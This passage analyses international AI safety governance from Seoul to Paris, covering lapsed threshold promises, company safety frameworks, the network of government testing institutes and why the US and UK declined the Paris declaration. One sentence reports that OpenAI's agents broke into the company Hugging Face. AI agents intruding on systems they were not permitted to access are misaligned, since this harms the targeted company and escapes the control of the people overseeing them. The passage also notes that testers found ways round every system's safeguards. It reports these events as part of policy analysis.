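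On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour side event on thresholds at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The OECD's announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), referred to the ambition that ministers had agreed at Seoul. Agnes Delaborde, who chaired the safety working group in the summit's track on trust in AI, gave one of the introductions. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the UK institute and the nuclear and aviation fields.

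They discussed whether AI could copy the probability limits of older industries. Some thought AI was too new and too varied in its uses for anyone to estimate the odds of harm, and others replied that nuclear power had also been new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Afterwards the OECD's blog post listed the open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus, and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. These questions cover most of what the Seoul clause left out. The post concluded that the discussions at Paris had "started this urgent process", although under W3 governments were supposed to have proposals ready by then.

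Part of the explanation is that W3 made nobody responsible. The Seoul co-chairs had no authority over the other signatories, and France, the next host, had set a much wider programme. The Conservative government that had promised British leadership lost office in July 2024. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November and took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Each change could have left the work without a sponsor, but officials at the British institute were still working on thresholds in February 2025, so Britain had not dropped the subject.

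The evidence for lost support is therefore mixed. Governments let their promise to write a plan lapse, missing their own deadline without public explanation after officials had begun preparatory work. That is more of a retreat than anything that followed from the Bletchley Declaration. But the preparatory work consisted of surveys and discussions, and there is no sign that any government assigned anyone to draft a threshold. The experts they would have relied on were still divided over how to set one, and China had not joined the promise.

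After Paris, campaigners and researchers took up the task. In September 2025, ahead of the UN General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to coordinate on enforceable limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a later closed meeting where 76 experts from 16 countries, including some from government institutes and AI companies, tried to identify unacceptable risks, a step that ministers had planned to finish before Paris.

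### What the companies promised

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies had made a separate and firmer promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies, which include the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government declined to sign the ministerial statement the next day.

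The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, required every company to publish a safety framework by the French summit. In it, the company would:

- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples;
- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
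- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

The companies did better than the governments on two of the five tests, because each company was responsible for a specific document with a fixed deadline. By promising not to deploy, the companies also specified a response, which ministers had left vague. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this promise a "strong pre-commitment".

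The companies' promise is weaker than it looks, because each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. A company may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. No outside body checks compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. The companies agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments were party to. If the ministers had carried out W3, companies would have had a common standard to align with. Instead, they set thresholds largely on their own, which was the arrangement that experts in the OECD survey liked least.

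Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International Scientific Report, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought international agreement on the red lines themselves was vital.

### Who kept the promise

Four more companies joined later, and the British government added new signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline.

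| | Framework published by March 2025 | No framework by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original 16 signatories, including the best-known American developers, had therefore done what they promised, at least on paper. Some had published frameworks before Seoul, so the summit did not produce all ten. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies. One of these was Zhipu.ai, whose signature had been among the summit's more encouraging results because it suggested that Chinese developers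 might accept the same rules as their American rivals.

A company could also publish a framework without doing everything it had promised. The companies had agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that OpenAI's framework did not do so. Google DeepMind described its misuse thresholds in words, as degrees of "uplift", or extra help to a would-be attacker, and gave few details of the analysis behind them.

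The problem persisted into 2026. That September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a research workshop, reported that company thresholds were still largely qualitative. Its example was "meaningful uplift" with biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right danger, but nobody can enforce it consistently without a number. The industry has worked on the problem, and the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on biological thresholds alone, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). But it is hard to show that a company has broken its own rule when the company decides what "meaningful" means.

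An earlier set of promises suggests what to expect when nobody monitors compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments that the Biden administration had secured from 2023 onwards. Based only on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, the average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, while 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, since secrecy about security can be sensible. Wang and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the White House's failure to create a way to monitor the commitments. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its word.

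## The network of government institutes that test AI models

A government can check a company's claims about a model only if it has staff who can test the model. Governments began building that capacity at Bletchley. The Seoul promise on thresholds lapsed, but the testing institutes and the network that links them are still at work. Apart from the scientific report, they are the longest-lasting practical cooperation between governments to come out of the early summits.

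### The testing session at Bletchley

Ten countries and the European Union attended the meeting on testing that Britain held on the summit's second day. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not attend. Ten companies also took part, eight of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

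In the chair's statement, which the UK government published the same day, the participants agreed that testers should look for harmful capabilities before and after a company releases a model. Governments planned to invest in their own testing and work towards shared methods. They also planned to share results with countries where a model would be in use, but only when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

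The companies agreed that working with governments on tests was important. None committed in the statement to hand over a particular model, to do so by a particular date, or to act on the testers' findings. Each government also agreed to oversee outside testing of the models developed on its own territory, working with other governments "as appropriate". Because most of the leading developers were American, this gave the United States the strongest position from the start.

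Britain's contribution was its new AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, said that steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring accidents and creating tests together. The British government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, changed "may include" to "will include", much as the government had strengthened the promise on thresholds.

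The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but did not become members, while Kenya joined without having signed. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Kenya's membership to a September announcement by the American secretaries of state and commerce.

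The members' mission statement, published by Canada's innovation ministry as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes their institutes as "technical organisations" that would help governments understand risks and suggest solutions. The members chose four areas of work, none of which involves deciding whether a company may release a model: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development.

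The network also announced more than $11 million for research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American institute, set out the pledges in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet on the launch:

| Giver | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its foreign aid agency USAID | $3.8 million |
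| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and charities | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The total comes to about $11.3 million if it includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. According to the announcement, the money was for research on synthetic content (images, audio and text made by AI), which can be used for fraud or sexual abuse. USAID's share was also meant for wider work on responsible AI in poorer countries. Fraud and sexual abuse are real harms, but ministers in Seoul had singled out biological weapons and loss of control.

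Members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, but left how to apply them for further discussion. The announcement that launched this international forum on methods also created a national task force in the United States for the most dangerous subjects. The American institute would lead it, working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks.

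### What the joint test found

Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did not require the company's permission because Meta had released the model openly. They used school mathematics problems, a reading exercise that included questions with no answer, and questions in fourteen languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the purpose was to learn how to test together, and that the institutes knew the mathematics and reading exercises were probably too easy for leading models.

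| Exercise | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| Reading, F1 score (%) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, so their mathematics scores should have matched closely. But Singapore's first result was more than six points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final number. The gap almost disappeared once they corrected these differences.

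The reading scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. They differed partly because the American team told the model to reason first and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the others gave it only basic ones. Both approaches are valid, since the American one comes closer to the best the model can do and the other to what a casual user would get.

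This difference would be a serious problem for a risk threshold. If governments had set a limit of 80% on the reading exercise, the same model would have crossed it in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. To share a threshold, governments would therefore have to agree on how to run the test as well as on the number, and the network was the obvious place to work out a method. The institutes also found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, and concluded that native speakers should help design future tests.

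### New names after Paris

The network's members had planned further joint tests for the Paris summit. But negotiators there left the network's work out of the final declaration, Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. The omission removed a public sign that leaders were waiting for the results, but it did not close the network, whose members had never depended on a summit text for their authority.

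On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. According to Cronica Web's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*, the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks. Cronica Web presented the change as Prime Minister Keir Starmer's attempt to move closer to the Trump administration. That may well have been a motive, but the institute kept its work on severe risks, the subject that had made Bletchley distinctive.

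The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that the centre would keep American AI secure while helping it to advance. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, the centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and represent the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

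An institute with that last task can still compare test methods with foreign colleagues, but it would find it much harder to help them write common limits on what American companies may release.

The renaming continued in May 2026, when NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other bodies, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI was renamed again soon afterwards.

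| Body | Name at launch | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (by October 2026) |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

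### Money and leadership

An institute's budget is a better guide to political will than its name. Britain gave its institute £100 million at the start and, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, another £240 million in 2025, giving it about £66 million a year. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the American centre in the 2026 financial year, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the centre's budget at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. On either American figure, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends a small fraction of what Britain does on its testing institute.

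In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed, although the senior Democrat on the panel said she would have supported it.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the department gave no reason. Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had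 recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

### The network's work under its new name

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and adopted the network's present name. Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the new name as a return to long-term priorities and a response to the pace of AI development, but does not say why the network dropped the word "safety". All ten founding members remained, including the United States.

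*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British institute (UK AISI) in February 2026, listed principles that the network's members shared. Testers should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are. Members had not settled whether every test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or how much testers should publish about dangerous capabilities.

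The network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which includes advice on how to choose a test, make scores comparable and draw out a model's full ability. The three institutes ran into these problems in 2024, so the work did move forward. But the guidance is for outside organisations that test AI, and it does not oblige companies to submit to tests. The network planned to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

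It is harder to tell whether the United States still takes an active part. UK AISI lists it as a member, and the guidance builds on a NIST document. But the three accompanying papers came from Singapore, Canada and France, and the US centre has stopped publishing its own results, which sets a poor example for the principle that others should be able to repeat them. The evidence supports continued membership and some technical influence, but the United States no longer leads the network as it did in San Francisco.

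China remains outside the network. Lee and Hedlin point out that it has no specialised central body like the American centre, and that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. Even if China were invited, its government would have to decide who should attend.

### Who may test American models

The British institute had little guarantee of access to new models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, though his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

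Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had examined them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that the developers were "American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

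The request did not clearly breach any commitment. At Bletchley, governments had recognised that each had the leading role in testing models made in its own territory, and at Seoul they had said only that they might share information. Britain's agreements with the companies were voluntary, and it had no right to insist.

British ministers lobbied Washington directly. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was already working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before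 Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### Survival and purpose

The network has survived changes of government in several member countries, including the United States, perhaps because membership requires so little. No member has to open a model to foreign testers, pass a law or restrain a company, so an administration hostile to international regulation could stay in without changing its policy. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, is more positive and counts the network among the most tangible results of the summits. The joint test gives her some support, since the three institutes together found errors that each might have missed alone.

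One could also argue that the network lost its purpose, because a test is of limited use if nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. The British institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, illustrates this problem. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, and that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. It also said that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

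The network's test results were never tied to a decision. The thresholds promised at Seoul would have changed this by fixing the result at which governments expected a company to act. When that promise lapsed, the institutes could still measure danger, but their measurements had no set consequences. The modest aims that helped the network survive therefore also explain why it has so little effect on what companies release.

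In the United States, testing has moved closer to government decision-making. The American centre now has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October 2026 that three of the centre's senior officials would join the president's staff. The White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic fits this pattern. Washington became less willing to let allies see new models first as the test results became more useful to it.

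Finlay proposes linking the institutes to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, so that governments outside the network could help choose what testers measure. That could give China a say without requiring it to build an institute first. Each government would still decide what to do about a model that did badly in tests.

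## Paris, February 2025: the text, its drafts and the two refusals

France had agreed at Bletchley to host the next full summit. Ministers at Seoul made that summit the deadline for proposals on risk thresholds, but the French government controlled its programme and gave it a different subject. French officials made most of the decisions in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president of the United States, so Donald Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025 does not explain the whole change.

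### What France settled in 2024

The name had changed by 22 May 2024, when ministers called the French event the "AI Action Summit" in their Seoul statement. The day before, President Emmanuel Macron had joined the Seoul leaders by video from the Élysée Palace, where he also spoke to technology executives and politicians about France's plans. According to *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024), he called the contest over AI "an existential battle" for France and Europe. He meant that their ability to create wealth depended on it, whereas in the debate around Bletchley "existential" had referred to the survival of humanity. He promised €400 million for AI at nine universities and a new investment fund, with a quarter of the money coming from the state.

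The summit's working groups began in June. Macron put Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired France's national commission on AI, in charge of the preparations. In the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note to other EU governments dated 26 November, France listed five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the subject of the whole Bletchley summit, had no theme of its own and came under trust.

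In the same note, France proposed three main results:

- a platform to help all countries build up their AI capacity;
- more environmentally sustainable AI;
- a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance.

None of these concerned dangerous capabilities in frontier models. French officials listed risks including misinformation, discrimination, malicious use and a wider digital divide. They left out loss of control, which France had acknowledged at both earlier summits, and did not mention the thresholds that ministers had promised for Paris. The three results follow naturally from the five themes that the groups had been working on since June, though Trump's election, three weeks before the officials wrote the note, could have influenced it.

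In the group on governance, for example, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. They aimed to find points of consensus and map the field of AI governance, including its technical standards and safety frameworks. Although officials had time and a deadline, they worked on describing existing rules.

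By Trump's inauguration, France had therefore settled the name, the themes and the main results it wanted. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), published two days later, presents the same five themes and much the same three aims. Some of the vocabulary was also in place. At a hearing on 5 February, a deputy asked whether the word "inclusive" in one session's title pointed to AI with a political agenda. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier and not for political reasons, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

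She also told the deputies that the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The largest figure came on the opening day, 10 February, when Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of private investment from French and foreign sources, much of it for data centres. He thought that, relative to the size of each economy, this matched American announcements such as the $500 billion Stargate project that Trump had just presented. He said France had 35 sites ready and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of mostly nuclear electricity the year before, so investors could simply "plug, baby, plug". He urged them to choose Europe and France for AI, adding that this was "exactly what this summit is about".

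The ambition dated from the previous May, though the sum was new in February. The European Commission announced a €200 billion plan the next day. Within hours it also dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, Hersey reported.

### From the drafts to the final text

In the final statement, governments set six priorities, including wider access to AI, protection against market concentration, and sustainability. Their most concrete measure was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" with nine founding countries. This appears to be the venture that Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* calls Current AI, which had $400 million in initial funding from the French government, Google, foundations and others. Italy endorsed the statement but reserved its decision on joining the platform because it lacked enough information, according to the Council of the European Union.

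On the dangers of advanced AI, the Paris texts compare with the earlier ones as follows.

| Text | Warning of severe harm | What governments undertook on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Risk-based policies in each country; another summit in 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Severe risk if a model could help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight | An ambition to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
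| Early Paris draft, undated | Hersey quotes none | "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments |
| Leaked Paris draft, 30 January 2025 | None | "we note the voluntary commitments"; further work on information integrity and transparency |
| Final Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | None | The same as in the leaked draft |

The word "risks" occurs once in the final text, where governments promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to information integrity. They describe the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety but do not repeat the warning from Bletchley or the definitions of severe risk from Seoul.

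Replacing "clear monitoring" with "we note" removed the only task that the Paris drafts are known to have given governments on frontier AI safety. To "note" a commitment is only to acknowledge that it exists. A government that had agreed to monitor progress would have had to find out, and perhaps say, that six of the 16 companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul still had none some weeks after the Paris summit. The early wording did not specify who would do the monitoring, so it would not have fully met the test of verification, but it came closer than anything governments signed at Bletchley.

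Hersey does not date the early draft. The draft of 30 January already contains the final wording, so negotiators had dropped the promise by then, ten days into Trump's presidency. Axios reported that the Biden administration had contributed to the drafting. Negotiators may therefore have dropped the promise under either president, and any of the governments involved, including the French hosts, could have asked for this.

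The text hardly changed after 30 January. *Leaked*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, printed that day's draft in full, and the final statement repeats it almost word for word. One sentence on governance differs in the version sent to EU governments on 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). There the participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In both the January draft and the final statement they only take note of discussions in international bodies, so more than one version was evidently in circulation. Singh and Verdier published the results of the mapping under their own names.

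Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that negotiators had cut back on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance as well as safety. For example, governments meant to "close all digital divides" in what seems to be an earlier version of the statement, quoted in Asians in Tech's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work*, a copy of a pledge that the Élysée released for the summit. In the final text they "bridge" them.

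The text was diluted partly because the summit was so large. Britain had capped Bletchley at about 100 people from some 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* points out that this suited France's search for investors but made agreement much harder. The summit's size probably made late changes harder too, since all the EU delegations had approved the text by 6 February and would have had to be consulted again about any substantial revision for Washington or London.

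### Who signed

Sources disagree about how many signed. The BBC counted 60 countries, CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories. Much of the confusion comes from the first official list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has 73 entries, including Estonia twice, the United Nations, several campaign groups and the company Hugging Face.

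The comparison uses the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), whose 58 countries and two unions match the BBC's total of 60. Cambodia is the only country on the Canadian list missing from the Élysée's, which suggests a late signature or a correction.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed at Paris. The six that did not sign were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. Another 36 countries that had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration signed at Paris, among them Armenia, Senegal and Uruguay. Of the ten countries behind the Seoul leaders' declaration, all but the United States and the United Kingdom signed. China, which had not joined the ministerial statement at Seoul, endorsed the Paris text.

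In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other Bletchley participants refused to sign. "Refused" may be too strong for Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. He does not explain why they did not sign, and a country can be missing from a list because its delegation lacked authority to sign or its government was still considering the text.

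### The American objections

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, Reuters reported. Vice President JD Vance, who led the delegation, warned the summit against excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI but did not link these concerns to any passage in the statement. Accounts of the American position therefore depend on unnamed sources. According to CSIS, Washington reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The new administration also opposed such language at home, and the statement's title included two of the words to which it reportedly objected, "inclusive" and "sustainable".

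*The Times* published a more specific account on the opening day. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, it reported that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the United Nations repeatedly. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the January draft, and French officials had left loss of control out of their list of risks in November. If the report is accurate, France rejected two of the American conditions and had already met the third for its own reasons.

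Vance's refusal to sign is weak evidence that Washington abandoned a safety plan, because the statement set no thresholds and did not warn of catastrophe. The Trump administration and the French organisers both wanted to talk about opportunity and investment, and they disagreed about the environment and international institutions.

### The British reason

A spokesperson told the BBC that the British government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but thought it provided too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a Downing Street spokesman saying that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security".

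This is a fair description of the text. The statement does not mention national security, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The footnote attributes this limit to previous summits, but governments at Bletchley had still discussed cyberattacks and biotechnology. On governance, the participants reaffirmed plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel at the United Nations without saying how these would relate to the summits or the testing institutes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. But the government had complained about omissions, so it may not have disagreed with anything in the text.

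The text would have needed additions to meet the British complaint and cuts to meet the American one. A short statement on security might have suited both governments, but France had spent eight months preparing a summit on a different subject.

Many people suspected that London was following Washington. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that Britain would hold back after the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. Downing Street denied that this was the reason, saying "This isn't about the US". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer the week before that if the United States declined to sign, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". He also objected to the leaked draft itself, calling it platitudes and complaining that it had nothing concrete on research or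 government testing. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

Ministers added little in the following months. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the government intended to suggest amendments, and on 26 February the science minister, Lord Vallance, replied with the same two complaints about governance and national security, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 29 April Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Twycross (2025), a July letter from the culture department to another peer, repeats the February explanation almost word for word.

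The strongest evidence for the official account is that Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on cybersecurity and sustainability, as the BBC and Twycross note. A government copying the Americans would have had good reason to avoid the sustainability one. Two things count against the official account. Britain could have signed the Paris text and recorded its reservations, as Italy did over the AI platform. A year later, Britain also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is mostly about access to AI and which the United States signed too. Britain's concern about national security was probably genuine, since the government renamed its testing institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit. It is much less clear that this concern would have kept Britain from signing if Washington had signed.

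### The safety report and the company frameworks

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes that the organisers relegated discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on new security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. RUSI's commentary *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall with the words "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

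According to CSIS, many companies had their frameworks ready, but none presented one at the summit. They used the stage to talk about innovation and launch products. The RUSI commentary attributes the absence of frameworks to the programme, which included no follow-up from the companies. Either way, governments missed their best opportunity to compare the frameworks and ask the remaining companies for theirs.

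Safety was still actively discussed elsewhere in the city. There were around 100 side events, and CSIS described Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, as "omnipresent" at them. The day before the summit opened, a conference called AI Safety Connect launched a catalogue of safety tools. Very little from these events got into the Paris agreement. In the slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott, a participant, notes discussions that involved the national safety institutes and asks how the content of such events could get into the agreements that leaders sign.

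China's role was mixed. At an event on 9 February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, told Bengio that the report was "very, very long" and that she had managed to read only the first 100 of the Chinese translation's 400 pages. Hersey took this as disparagement, though it could also have been a mild joke. According to CSIS, China also announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that Chinese experts were in Paris calling for cooperation on risk.

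### The organisers' defence

French officials defended the programme mainly on grounds of balance. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", Bouverot told AFP, in a report carried by The News. She told the French deputies that people who understood AI and experimented with it would fear it less and would see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. The organisers wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. They also wrote that people around the world had told them they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance.

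The organisers also had their own concerns about AI's harms. Milmo (2025), in *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit*, reported that Bouverot opened the summit with a speech on the environmental cost of AI and called its current course unsustainable. A country with little AI industry might reasonably care more about access, jobs and electricity than about the behaviour of models that only a few companies can build. The wider programme attracted many such countries, and China signed the resulting statement.

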